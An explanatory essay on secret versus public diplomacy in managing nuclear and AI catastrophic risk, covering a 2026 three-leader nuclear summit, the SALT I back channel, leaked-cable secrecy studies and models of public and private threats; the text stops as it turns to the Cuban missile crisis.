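# Closed and Public Deliberation in Managing Catastrophic Risks from Nuclear Weapons and AI

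## What closed and public deliberation mean, and the stages of an agreement

Governments trying to prevent nuclear war or a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) do much of their talking in private. *Closed deliberation* is discussion among decision-makers who keep its content from the public while they talk. *Public deliberation* is open argument about a decision before it is made, in legislatures, the news media, elections and political movements. An international agreement usually involves both, because leaders who bargain in private still need people at home to accept the result.

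On 19 November 2026, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen, China, with nuclear weapons on the agenda. They talked behind closed doors for roughly 70 minutes, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*. They then released a declaration of four short points. Two sentences of the text, printed in People's Daily's *Full text* (2026), concern nuclear weapons. One repeats that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and the other promises a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation. Lotz (2026), in *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal*, found no arms reductions in the declaration and no timetable for negotiating any.

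### Nuclear weapons, AI and catastrophic risk

The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and existential risk more narrowly as the potential for human extinction. A catastrophic risk is *international* when one state's weapons or laboratories could bring disaster on the others and no state can remove the danger alone, which is why rivals who distrust each other end up talking about it.

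The statute gives nuclear war as an example, along with accidental or intentional threats from "emerging technologies". It does not name AI there, but scholars have been comparing AI with nuclear technology for years. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons about AI from nuclear history. These works mostly cite the same similarities: both technologies came out of scientific breakthroughs, both have civilian and military uses, states see strategic advantage in both, and the worst outcomes of either could be global.

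The reviewed authors also agree on many of the differences between nuclear weapons and AI. AI models are software, so inspectors have a harder time finding and counting them than warheads, which are physical objects. AI also develops faster, and private companies dominate it, whereas states controlled nuclear weapons early on. The reviewed authors saw no consensus about AI's dangers to match the one that followed Hiroshima. In the AI Frontiers article *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) add a strategic objection. They argue that a state either has a nuclear weapon or lacks one, and that even an old, crude bomb transforms its position, while the value of AI rises by degrees.

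These differences matter more for some AI systems than for others. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, concludes that a nuclear-style international structure may suit AI that poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that can be monitored. The largest models, trained in large data centres, fit this description better than a small program that anyone can copy. Verification may also be more manageable than it looks. Hatz cites an argument by Baker that inspectors could reduce the problem to a level that nuclear arms control has coped with if they focus on computer chips.

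Private ownership of AI is probably the most awkward difference for the study of diplomacy. Governments negotiating over nuclear weapons own the weapons, whereas governments negotiating over AI may be making promises about systems that belong to companies outside the negotiation.

### Four things that go by the name of secrecy

*Secret Diplomacy and the “Dirty Hand” Problem* (Bjola, 2014) describes secret diplomacy as international negotiation "without public scrutiny". This definition covers practices with quite different effects. In a talk summarised in the Fletcher Russia and Eurasia Program's *Secrecy and Mediation in the Russo‑Ukrainian War*, the negotiation scholar Mikhail Troitskiy distinguishes fully covert talks from "semi-secret" talks, which governments acknowledge while withholding the substance. Two further practices are separate from these because they concern something other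 than the talks themselves.

A government can hide that talks are taking place. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, negotiated secretly with North Vietnam from 1970 while publicly acknowledged peace talks continued. Bjola recounts that Kissinger later claimed it was the secret talks that made progress.

More often, as in Shenzhen, the public knows that a meeting took place but not what the participants said. Chinese state television reported that the three presidents had discussed the Korean Peninsula but gave no details, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to hold dialogue on nuclear risks*. The joint declaration does not mention Korea.

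Hiding an agreement's terms differs from negotiating in private because the secrecy continues after the bargaining ends. In April 1904 Britain and France published an agreement about Egypt and Morocco but kept several of its articles secret. One of these assigned part of Morocco to Spain's sphere of influence if the sultan lost control there. The public learned of the secret articles only in 1911. A promise that governments conceal in this way is a *secret commitment*. The term does not cover an open treaty that diplomats negotiated in private.

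Finally, governments and companies hide technical information, such as weapon designs, security flaws and manufacturing methods, sometimes even when the talks and terms are public. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) report in *Governing dual-use technologies* that the United States rejected a proposed way of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans germ weapons, out of concern for proprietary information. Technical secrecy can also begin long before any negotiation. The physicist Leó Szilárd urged his colleagues to keep quiet about nuclear fission before anyone had built a bomb. Grace, whose work is covered in Hatz's review, judges that he had limited or ambiguous success. Ord, also covered in the review, is more sceptical and points out that Soviet spies got through the security of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme.

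An argument for one of these practices is often a poor argument for another. The need to protect a warhead design does not justify concealing a treaty clause. Similarly, an argument for making a legislature wait for a text does not justify hiding a clause from it permanently, because the legislature can still reject the text after a delay but has no chance to reject a clause it never learns about.

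### From first contact to compliance

An agreement between rivals normally passes through five stages, each involving different people: unofficial exploration, official negotiation, signature, ratification and compliance.

Exploration often starts with people who have no power to commit their governments. Diplomats sort talks into numbered tracks, a practice dating to 1981, when the US diplomat Joseph Montville coined the phrase "Track Two diplomacy". Track I talks are between officials, and Track II talks are between private experts, typically academics, think-tank staff and retired officers. In Track 1.5, officials and private experts meet together, with the officials attending in an unofficial capacity, according to *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy* from the United States Institute of Peace (USIP). Neither Track 1.5 nor Track II has the official weight of a meeting between governments,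 which is much of their appeal, because participants can discuss things that their official counterparts cannot or will not.

The borders between tracks are blurry in practice. A private expert may arrive with something close to instructions from a ministry, and a serving general remains an official even when speaking "personally". NTI, a Washington non-profit that works on nuclear dangers, describes a US-China nuclear dialogue that brought together think-tank experts, retired officials and active government and military officials, which puts it in Track 1.5. Talks can also move from one track to another. The 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization grew out of Track II discussions that officials later took over.

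Delegations conduct official negotiations. Diplomats usually lead them, supported by military officers, lawyers and technical specialists, and presidents or ministers step in when the delegations cannot settle an issue. Sometimes leaders also open a *back channel*, a private line of communication between governments that bypasses the officials formally in charge of the talks. Kissinger did this with the Soviet ambassador during the SALT I arms talks. Wanis-St. John (2006), in *Back-Channel Negotiation*, defines back-channel negotiations as officially sanctioned and secret, and notes that they may run alongside the acknowledged talks or replace them. Pruitt (2008) uses the term more broadly, for secret communication between the leaderships of any opposing groups that aims at a settlement, including in disputes between employers and unions.

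On either definition, the participants in a back channel speak for people in power, which distinguishes it from Track II talks between experts, even discreet ones. This also keeps the number of participants small. Pruitt warns that relying heavily on back channels can produce "flimsy agreements" that have too narrow a base or omit major issues, though he thinks negotiators can avoid this by spending enough time building a broad central coalition.

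Signature is largely ceremonial, but it is normally when outsiders first see the text. Leaders or ministers sign, often in front of cameras. If the treaty requires ratification, signing does not yet bind the state to its terms. In the meantime, general treaty law requires the state only to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose.

Ratification is domestic approval, and it brings in people who took no part in the bargaining. In the United States, a treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the senators present, usually after committee hearings where officials defend the text. A president can instead conclude an *executive agreement*, an international agreement made without that vote. Even where no legislature votes, an agreement needs informal ratification by whoever can block it, such as the armed forces or a ruling party. Troitskiy warns that after long secrecy, domestic audiences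 who feel caught off guard by a deal may reject it, so he advises mediators to brief legislators and allies confidentially before the terms become public.

Deliberation becomes closed again at the compliance stage. Wasil and colleagues describe the commission created by START I, a 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear arms. Its members were diplomats, military officials and technical experts from both sides. The commission met several times a year, either side could call a special session, and every decision required consensus. Its proceedings were confidential, and it passed agreed outcomes to the relevant agencies of the two governments. Inspectors from each country visited the other's bases and plants, escorted by the host government. A dispute that the two sides cannot resolve this way may still become public. In January 2023 the US State Department reported to Congress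 that Russia was violating New START, a later treaty in the same series. Russia had refused to reschedule inspections and had failed to meet in the treaty's commission since October 2021.

### The argument over open diplomacy

People have argued for more than a century about how much of this should happen in the open. Before 1914 the European powers made treaties without telling their parliaments the terms or, in some cases, that the treaties existed. Germany and Russia, for instance, promised each other neutrality in the Reinsurance Treaty of 1887 and told neither the public nor Germany's ally Austria-Hungary. When war came, many critics blamed such treaties. In November 1917 the Bolshevik government in Russia began publishing the secret wartime treaties it had found in the tsar's archives. Two months later US President Woodrow Wilson opened his Fourteen Points for a peace settlement with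 a demand for "open covenants of peace, openly arrived at".

Read literally, the last three words, "openly arrived at," would rule out private negotiation as well as secret treaties. But at the Paris Peace Conference of 1919, Wilson and the leaders of Britain, France and Italy settled the main terms in small private meetings. This was less of a reversal than it looks. In a 1918 letter to his secretary of state, Wilson had explained that he objected to secret agreements and had never meant to forbid private discussion of delicate matters.

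Harold Nicolson, a British diplomat who had served at the conference, turned the distinction into a rule. In *Diplomacy* (1939), he argued that a country's policy, including the commitments it takes on, should be open and under democratic control, while professionals should carry it out through confidential negotiation. The rule therefore excludes hidden terms but permits private talks. It works best when a government has fixed its aims before it starts to bargain. It is harder to apply to a back channel, because two or three people may be choosing their country's aims as they negotiate, which makes the policy confidential too.

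International law takes a similar position on hidden terms. Article 102 of the United Nations Charter obliges member states to register every treaty and international agreement with the UN Secretariat, which publishes it. The penalty for not registering a treaty is mild. Its parties cannot invoke it before any UN organ, including the International Court of Justice, but it can still bind them. Article 102 does not require open negotiation or cover political declarations that create no legal duty. Putin told a news conference that nobody would be forced to comply with the Shenzhen declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

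The first formal plan for controlling nuclear weapons went before the United Nations itself. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal, countries would have handed all dangerous nuclear activities to an international body. It failed, and the explanation that Hatz takes from Zaidi and Dafoe has several parts: Cold War tension, fears for sovereignty, domestic political manoeuvring and excessive secrecy. The main agreements since then have come closer to Nicolson's pattern of private bargaining and a published text:

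- The Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963) bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water; the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated it.
- SALT I (1972) froze the number of American and Soviet long-range missile launchers for five years, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, signed the same day, restricted defences against such missiles.
- SALT II (1979) set equal ceilings on both countries' long-range missile launchers and bombers, but the US Senate never voted on it.
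- The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty (1987) eliminated an entire category of American and Soviet missiles, as Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* notes.
- New START (2010) limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, and expired in February 2026.

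## How much of nuclear arms control is done in private

Governments conduct nearly all of their bargaining over nuclear weapons in private but publish most of what they finally agree to. No single percentage can express this, because the private share depends on whether one counts meetings, documents, decisions or the terms of the agreement.

If measured by the number of negotiating meetings, nearly all nuclear arms control is done in private. The official arms talks of the Cold War were held behind closed doors, as the secret ones were, but the public knew the official talks were taking place. Legislators debated the same weapons in public, sometimes fiercely, but did not negotiate with Moscow.

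Counting documents gives a lower figure because foreign ministries produce a lot of routine paperwork that they do not classify. Outsiders also do not know how many documents exist, so they must estimate the total before calculating a share.

Decisions differ too much in importance to simply be counted. During SALT I, for example, one decision was to limit missiles and missile defences together, and another was when a freeze would start. Counting them equally would make the official delegations look far more important than they were.

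Governments look most open when judged by the terms of their treaties, because anyone can read the text of SALT I or New START. But a treaty's text contains only what the negotiators chose to include, and the most consequential thing about SALT I may be that they left out a limit on multiple-warhead missiles.

### What leaked cables reveal about diplomatic secrecy

Documents are the easiest of these to count, and a leak gave researchers an unusual chance to do so. In November 2010 WikiLeaks began releasing more than 250,000 cables, the written messages that pass between the US State Department and its embassies. Scholars usually have to work with what a government has chosen to declassify, but the leak gave them documents that the government had meant to withhold. *Dimensions of Diplomacy* (Gill and Spirling, 2014) uses these cables to study what American diplomats keep from the public.

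Gill and Spirling analysed the 163,958 embassy cables written from 2005 onwards. Of these, 10,195 were Secret, 87,270 were Confidential and 66,493 were Unclassified. They grouped the Secret and Confidential cables, 59 per cent of the total, as "restricted". The cables cover everything embassies write about, including visas, farming and air travel, so this figure does not measure how much of nuclear arms control is done in private.

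State Department staff give each cable one or more subject tags. Gill and Spirling estimated how much each tag raised or lowered the probability that a cable was restricted, controlling for its other tags and the embassy that sent it. The arms control and disarmament tag was among those that raised the probability most, while tags for trade promotion, travel and public relations lowered it.

Gill and Spirling also tested whether subject matter alone explains which cables were restricted. They paired restricted cables with unrestricted ones from the same embassy with identical tags, then used machine learning to find the words that best distinguished the two groups. These were words such as "said", "told", "ambassador", "meet" and "discuss", which people use to report conversations, and few of them concerned weapons or threats. Gill and Spirling therefore distinguish *substantive secrecy*,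 which protects sensitive information such as military capabilities, from *procedural secrecy*, which protects a conversation because the people in it expect confidentiality.

A cable's subject and its wording seem to predict about equally well whether it was restricted. Guessing "restricted" for every cable would be right 59 per cent of the time. A statistical model that used only the subject tags classified 78.8 per cent of the cables correctly, and one that used only the 50 most predictive words classified 78.9 per cent correctly. Arms control is probably kept secret both because the subject is sensitive and because the work consists largely of confidential conversations.

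The sample has serious gaps, however. Cables carry serial numbers, so the numbers on the leaked ones can be used to estimate how many others exist. *Estimating the Severity of the WikiLeaks U.S. Diplomatic Cables Disclosure* (Gill and Spirling, 2015) uses this method and puts the leak at about 5 per cent of all cables from the period, with large differences between embassies and years. "Unclassified" is also only a rough proxy for "public", because it means that the government could release a cable, and many unclassified cables stay in the files.

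For arms control, the most important gap in the 2005–2010 cables is that they include no Top Secret documents. The Office of the Historian's *A Key Point in Our Relationship*, a State Department list of documents from early 1971, includes Kissinger's records of his meetings with the Soviet ambassador. Several of these, from White House files, are marked "Top Secret; Sensitive; Exclusively Eyes Only". A leak of a quarter of a million State Department cables in 1971 would not have included the year's most important conversations about arms control.

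### SALT I: one agreement, two negotiations

Historians can reconstruct those conversations because Nixon secretly recorded his meetings and both governments later opened their files. Between 16 February and 31 May 1971 alone, the tapes captured about 100 substantial discussions of SALT, according to Garrity and Mahan's *Nixon and Arms Control*.

The official talks opened in Helsinki on 17 November 1969 and then alternated between Helsinki and Vienna, in sessions lasting several months. Gerard Smith, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), led the American delegation, and Vladimir Semenov led the Soviet one. The Soviet Union was rapidly adding long-range missiles on land and in submarines. The United States had stopped adding launchers, but it planned a more ambitious missile defence, Safeguard. The United States wanted to limit missiles and missile defences together.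 In December 1970 the Soviet Union formally proposed limiting the defences first, which would have let it keep adding missiles in the meantime.

Nixon and Kissinger decided to bypass their own officials to break this impasse. On 9 January 1971 Kissinger went to the Soviet embassy in Washington with an offer for the ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. The United States would accept an agreement on missile defences if the Soviet Union did not start building new land-based missile launchers until the two sides had a formal agreement on offensive weapons. An American proposal on submarine missiles would follow. Nixon and the Soviet leadership would record the framework in an exchange of letters, and the official delegations would then work out the details. By 10 February Dobrynin had confirmed that the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, agreed in principle, although it still preferred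 an agreement on defences alone.

Some of the documents from these weeks were written to mislead. In February Nixon had a letter ready for the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that was meant to hide the progress in the back channel, according to History News Network's *Death of a Diplomat and a New START in Arms Control*. Nixon and Kissinger mainly wanted to keep that progress from the State Department. Kissinger told Nixon admiringly that Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, had edited the letter and "actually strengthened it".

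The American delegation returned to Vienna on 15 March without knowing about any of this. The back channel meanwhile went quiet because Soviet leaders were busy with a party congress. On 23 April Dobrynin accepted that the two sides could discuss offensive limits before completing an agreement on defences (Kieninger 2016, *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*).

Kissinger and Dobrynin spent the next four weeks negotiating the wording. Kissinger pressed Dobrynin to add the word "simultaneously" to Kosygin's letter, so that neither agreement could be made without the other. Dobrynin replied that the letter already implied this and that going back to the Politburo would cause delay and ill will. Kissinger gave way and instead wrote memoranda setting out the American interpretation.

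At noon on 20 May 1971, Nixon read a joint statement on television while the Soviet government released it in Moscow. The two governments said they would concentrate that year on limiting missile defences and that, "together with concluding an agreement to limit ABMs" (anti-ballistic missiles), they would agree on "certain measures" concerning offensive weapons.

Senior American officials learned of the deal only shortly before the television announcement. Kissinger told Smith early on 19 May. Nixon then told the secretary of state, William Rogers, and Kissinger told the secretary of defence, Melvin Laird, that afternoon. The cabinet and congressional leaders heard on the morning of the broadcast. Nixon feared someone might resign in protest, so his staff had prepared a cover story. In a February meeting with Rogers, Nixon had mentioned "writing a letter or something", and he later cited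 this remark as proof that he had consulted Rogers.

On 19 May, the day before the announcement, the Senate voted on a proposal to halve the number of American troops in Europe, a question closely tied to relations with Moscow. Nixon did not tell the leading senators about the announcement either, even though it might have helped him win the vote. Garrity and Mahan think he wanted to keep the dramatic effect and probably also worried that the deal would collapse at the last moment.

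Turning the breakthrough into an agreement took another year. The delegations resumed work in Helsinki in July and found that their governments disagreed about what the back channel had settled. In April 1972 Kissinger travelled secretly to Moscow to rescue the talks, and he was still working out final details after Nixon arrived for the summit in May. Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, then signed the ABM Treaty and the five-year freeze on offensive missiles.

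The back channel mostly supplied the framework and broke later deadlocks, while the delegations did much of the detailed work:

| Term | Where the two sides dealt with it |
|---|---|
| Pairing an ABM treaty with a temporary freeze on offensive missiles | The Kissinger–Dobrynin channel, January to May 1971 |
| Freeze on land-based missile launchers | Kissinger offered it in the channel; the delegations argued over its starting date and scope |
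| Submarine missiles | Kissinger's January 1971 offer postponed them; the delegations disputed them; Soviet leaders gave Kissinger terms in Moscow in April 1972 |
| Missile defences for the two capitals | The American delegation proposed this in the official talks in April 1970, and the Soviet delegation quickly agreed |
| Number of missile-defence sites (two each) | Both: Kissinger suggested numbers to Dobrynin in January 1971, and the delegations continued the bargaining |
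| Better "hot line" between the capitals, and measures against accidental war | The official talks; the two governments signed these separately in September 1971 |
| Ban on multiple-warhead missiles | Neither: the White House had blocked a workable proposal in 1969–70 |

### Submarine missiles and the missing experts

Critics of the channel often cite the initial exclusion of submarine missiles from the freeze. Dobrynin could consult Foreign Ministry specialists who knew about the secret talks, but Kissinger would not discuss the talks with specialists at the State Department. Burr (2007), in *Kissinger Conspired With Soviet Ambassador*, quotes a February 1971 cable in which Dobrynin told Moscow that Kissinger was "noticeably apprehensive" about discussing details without professional expertise. Burr regards the exclusion as one of the pitfalls that American specialists could have helped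 Kissinger avoid.

Smith claimed in his memoir *Doubletalk* (1980) that he saw the problem as soon as Kissinger briefed him, and pointed out that the proposed freeze seemed to cover only land-based missiles. His account calls for caution, because Kissinger told Nixon that day that Smith had reacted very positively. Kissinger had also told Dobrynin in January that a separate American proposal on submarines would come later, which suggests that he postponed the issue knowingly, even if he underestimated the trouble it would cause.

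The final agreement did cover submarines. Kieninger gives the limits as 740 Soviet and 656 American submarine launchers, alongside 1,607 Soviet and 1,054 American land-based ones. A protocol let each side exceed its submarine limit if it retired older launchers, up to 950 for the Soviet Union and 710 for the United States. The higher Soviet numbers made the agreement easy for opponents such as Senator Henry Jackson to attack.

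A second drawback was vagueness. The May 1971 statement said only that the offensive measures would come "together with" the ABM agreement. American officials could read this as requiring parallel negotiations, but the Soviet delegation took it to mean that the ABM agreement would be negotiated first and the offensive freeze second, before both were signed. An experienced drafter might have caught the problem, though Kissinger did notice it and failed to get the word he wanted. Some of the ambiguity was needed to reach a deal in May.

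Running two negotiations also gave the Soviet side an advantage. Nixon and Kissinger complained that Soviet negotiators in Vienna formally proposed things that Kissinger had already rejected in private. Smith's delegation had no way of knowing about these rejections. Semenov, by contrast, knew at least some of what was happening in the back channel. In December 1970 he had irritated Kissinger by letting slip to Smith that the two governments were secretly discussing a summit.

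### Who was to blame for the MIRV omission

A MIRV, or multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, lets one missile carry several warheads and send each to a different target. SALT I limited missile launchers but not warheads, so the United States and the Soviet Union could keep adding warheads to their existing missiles. MIRVs also made a crisis more dangerous, because one missile could destroy several of the enemy's, which gave both sides a reason to strike first.

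Smith and other arms controllers blamed this failure on the White House's closed decision-making. Kieninger's chronology complicates that charge, because the main decisions came before the back-channel deal of 1971. In June 1969 Smith proposed that both countries "stop where we are", with a ban on MIRVs and missile defences. He warned that leaving weapons out of an agreement would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". Nixon, who saw MIRVs as a way to keep an American lead, forbade him to propose the plan to the Soviets.

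Under pressure from Congress, the Nixon administration offered a MIRV ban in April 1970. According to Kieninger, Nixon and Kissinger designed the offer so that Moscow would reject it. It required inspections on Soviet territory, which Moscow had always refused. It also banned testing and deployment but allowed production, at a time when the United States was well ahead in testing. The Soviets proposed instead to ban production and deployment but allow testing, with no inspections. By that summer the Americans had finished their tests, and Moscow was no longer interested in a ban on test flights.

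Pentagon planners doubted that the United States could reliably monitor Soviet missile defences, and they wanted MIRVs as insurance against a hidden defensive system. But Kissinger's scientific advisers and an outside committee led by John McCloy, a veteran presidential adviser, thought that American intelligence could safely monitor a ban without inspectors on the ground.

The public also had a say. In June 1969, 45 members of Congress warned against MIRVs and missile defences, and the Senate later voted 72 to 6 for a resolution to suspend the deployment of new offensive and defensive weapons. This public debate forced Nixon to make an offer. Because the planning was private, he could make one that he expected to fail, and senators who knew about the proposal could not tell what he intended.

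The back channel later made the omission harder to repair. In July 1971 Semenov explored the idea of banning missile defences completely. This would have weakened the case for MIRVs, since a major reason for having them was to overwhelm such defences. Smith wanted to respond at once, but Nixon refused, arguing that a ban would endanger the understanding of 20 May. Nobody knows whether the Soviet leadership would ever have accepted a ban on MIRVs, so the lost opportunity may be smaller than it looks.

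The American advantage was short-lived. In June 1972 Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, calculated that the United States had about 5,900 warheads on its missiles to the Soviet Union's 3,700. Kissinger assured senators that the lead would last as long as the agreement did. The Soviet Union began deploying its own MIRVs in 1974 and added roughly 500 warheads a year to its land-based force. ACDA had forecast in 1969 that by 1978 the largest Soviet missiles could each carry eight warheads.

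### Did the back channel break a deadlock?

Nixon and Kissinger defended the channel by pointing to its results. They argued that the normal process could not have produced an agreement, because the official talks had stalled and rival departments kept leaking their positions to the press. Their argument has some merit, since the delegations had met for more than a year without settling how to combine offensive and defensive limits, while Kissinger and Dobrynin did so in about four months.

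Smith disputed the claim that there had been a Soviet concession. He wrote in his memoir that Moscow had insisted from the beginning on linking offensive and defensive weapons, and had only partly moved away from the idea in late 1970. The White House had also helped create the deadlock. Kieninger notes that the Soviets proposed a separate agreement on missile defences through the back channel in mid-1970, and that Kissinger turned it down because he wanted to use the defences as leverage against Soviet missile-building. The deal of May 1971 gave each side part of what it had asked for, with a separate ABM agreement for Moscow and some accompanying limits on missiles for Washington.

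In *Nixon's Back Channel to Moscow* (2017), the historian Richard Moss credits the channel with short-term gains, since it served as a safety valve and gave the people using it a personal stake in better relations. But he judges it a weak foundation for lasting détente, the easing of tension between the two powers. The White House had deceived some of the officials who had to defend and extend SALT I. Rogers was visibly upset when Nixon told him, and Smith later wrote of "negotiating behind the back of all responsible Administration officials save the President".

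The record supports having a direct line between leaders more strongly than keeping it secret from everyone else. Kissinger had good reason to fear leaks, and Semenov's slip to Smith shows that the Soviet side could leak too. Still, Dobrynin had specialist help throughout, and Kissinger could have brought in one or two trusted experts on submarines and treaty drafting without telling whole departments.

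### The nuclear talks of 2026

The public knows about current talks only from what governments choose to release and what reporters find out. New START expired on 5 February 2026, ending the last treaty limits on the American and Russian arsenals. Diplomats discussed nuclear arms in Geneva that month, but no successor treaty was in place when Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen in November.

The main disagreement is public. Trump wants a new agreement that includes China. China has more than 600 warheads, whereas the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000, according to an Associated Press report in the Brandon Sun. Beijing has long answered that the two larger powers should make substantial cuts first. None of the three has published the terms on which it would change its position.

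Officials had played down hopes of a major deal at the Shenzhen summit, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026). Trump also met separately with each of the other two leaders that day, so the three-way session was only part of the private talks.

Afterwards the governments published their joint declaration, and the leaders made general remarks to reporters. Putin called the talks "useful and substantive", and Xi called them constructive. Hilotin (2026), in *'No winners in nuclear war'*, noted that the promised dialogue had no format or timetable. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, spoke of follow-up work by officials, according to The Korea Times. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, thought the meeting could at best start a process leading to sustained talks on reductions.

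Some further detail comes from state media and from *readouts*, the summaries that governments publish of their own private meetings, but both need careful reading. In his opening remarks, Trump said that the three countries were well placed to discuss "how to reduce the number of nuclear weapons on Earth". *Trump stresses responsibility of U.S., China, Russia for world peace, stability* (2026), an account of his remarks by China's official news agency, Xinhua, mentions preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and resolving disputes through dialogue, but not reducing arsenals. Beijing is under pressure over reductions, so the omission may be deliberate, or the article may just be short. Either way, a reader who relied on Xinhua would have missed Trump's main point.

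Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reports that Xi proposed regular high-level exchanges and a crisis-communication mechanism among the three powers. This was the most specific idea to emerge, but the declaration promises only a dialogue. Trump and Putin may have rejected the mechanism, left it for their officials to discuss, or accepted it without saying so.

Outsiders also cannot know how the leaders divided their time, whether anyone gave a private assurance, or whether a back channel prepared the meeting. A foreign ministry's denial would not rule out a back channel, because the ministry may not know about it. In the spring of 1971, Rogers could have told reporters in good faith that he knew of no secret arms talks with Moscow, while Kissinger was conducting them. Dobrynin's accounts of those talks became public in 2007, and for some of the meetings they are the only record.

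## What threats and concessions gain or lose by being private

Secrecy hides what leaders told each other from outsiders, and it also changes what the leaders can achieve by talking. A president who threatens a rival on television takes a political risk that he avoids by sending the same words through an ambassador. Political scientists disagree about which threat works better, because a public threat may be easier to believe but a rival can more easily give in to a private one.

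### Why a rival might believe a public threat

Governments have good reason to bluff. Each knows better than its rival how much it is willing to risk, and exaggerating may frighten the rival into conceding without a fight. Rivals discount what they hear because they know this, and because a bluffing leader can use exactly the same words as a determined one.

Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, argued that domestic politics can help a rival tell serious threats from bluffs. He assumed that a leader who backs down in a public confrontation suffers an *audience cost*, a political penalty at home for failing to carry out a threat. This penalty is added to whatever the country loses by conceding the disputed issue, and it grows as the confrontation goes on.

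Suppose a president values a retreat from a private threat at zero, a retreat from a public threat at minus 30, and a war at minus 20. If the rival resists a private threat, the president retreats, but if the threat was public he prefers to fight, because minus 20 is better than minus 30. A more reluctant president, who values war at minus 60, would retreat even from a public threat and end up at minus 30, so he has a strong reason not to make one. A rival who sees a public threat can therefore infer that the president is less likely to be bluffing.

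In this argument, public threats reveal how determined a leader already was, and they can also make a leader more determined. The second effect is dangerous because, as Snyder and Borghard (2011) point out in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, two leaders in Fearon's model can both commit themselves before either has learned how far the other will go. They can then end up fighting over something that neither originally thought worth a war.

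Fearon modelled a crisis as a contest of endurance in which each leader chooses at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. In the model, the visible military balance has no direct effect once the crisis has begun, because both leaders took it into account before they entered. The outcome then depends on which leader would suffer more politically at home for retreating. Fearon expected this to favour democracies, although autocratic leaders can also face angry audiences.

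The argument also assumes that foreign leaders realise the president would suffer at home for retreating. If they don't, his public commitment gives them no reason to yield and only makes his own retreat harder. *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* compared the approval a president could expect after each possible outcome of a crisis. In some circumstances, a president who backed down lost so much approval that he would prefer to fight a war he was not going to win. That would make his threat very credible, but also dangerous if the war might be nuclear.

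### Why a private threat might work anyway

Fearon's argument focuses on the audience of the leader who makes the threat. In *Efficient Secrecy*, Kurizaki (2007) modeled a crisis in which the threatened leader has an audience too. Giving in publicly to a foreign ultimatum is humiliating, and opponents at home will exploit it. Publicity therefore makes a threat more believable but also harder to give in to. Kurizaki found that a private threat of limited credibility can be as compelling as a fully credible public one.

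This example, again with invented numbers, shows how this can happen. The target government loses 40 if it yields to a demand privately. If it yields publicly, it loses another 30 at home, for a total of 70. If it refuses, it loses 100 when the threatening government carries out the threat and nothing when the threat was a bluff. The target chooses the option with the smaller expected loss.

Suppose the target thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a private threat is real. Its expected loss is 50 if it refuses and 40 if it yields, so it yields. Now suppose the other government makes the threat in public, and the target thinks there is a 65 per cent chance that it is real. The expected loss from refusing rises to 65, but the loss from yielding rises to 70, so the target refuses even though it finds the threat more credible.

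In general, with these costs, a private threat succeeds if the target believes it at more than 40 per cent, and a public threat needs more than 70 per cent. Quite small changes in the numbers reverse the result:

| Change to the example | Private threat (cost of refusing against yielding) | Public threat (cost of refusing against yielding) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 against 40: succeeds | 65 against 70: fails |
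| The target believes the public threat at 75% | 50 against 40: succeeds | 75 against 70: succeeds |
| Yielding in public adds 20, not 30 | 50 against 40: succeeds | 65 against 60: succeeds |
| The threat, if carried out, costs 110 | 55 against 40: succeeds | 71.5 against 70: succeeds |
| The target believes the private threat at 35% | 35 against 40: fails | 65 against 70: fails |

Whether a public threat succeeds where a private one fails depends on how much publicity raises the target's belief in the threat and how much it adds to the humiliation of backing down. If publicity raised that belief from 35 to 75 per cent, for example, Fearon's argument would hold. The dispute is about the size of these two effects.

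Governments that cannot keep secrets lose much of the benefit of private diplomacy, because a target that yields in private still risks exposure. In the example, a 20 per cent chance of a leak raises the expected loss from yielding privately to 46 (40 plus a fifth of 30), and the threat still succeeds. If the chance is above one third, the expected loss exceeds 50 and the private threat fails too.

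Kurizaki's historical example is the dispute over the border between Alaska and Canada. In 1903 President Theodore Roosevelt privately let British ministers know that if a joint tribunal failed to settle the border, he would have Americans mark it themselves. The British judge on the tribunal sided with the three American members. Canadians were furious, but the British government did not have to explain to its voters why it had given in to an American ultimatum.

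### Cuba, 1962: a public demand and a secret promise

In the Cuban missile crisis, President John F. Kennedy made his demand in public and his most awkward concession in private. On 4 September 1962, with Republicans attacking him over Soviet arms shipments to Cuba, he warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles there. On 22 October he announced on television that it had done so, demanded that it remove them, and ordered a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine. Six days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles, and Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba.

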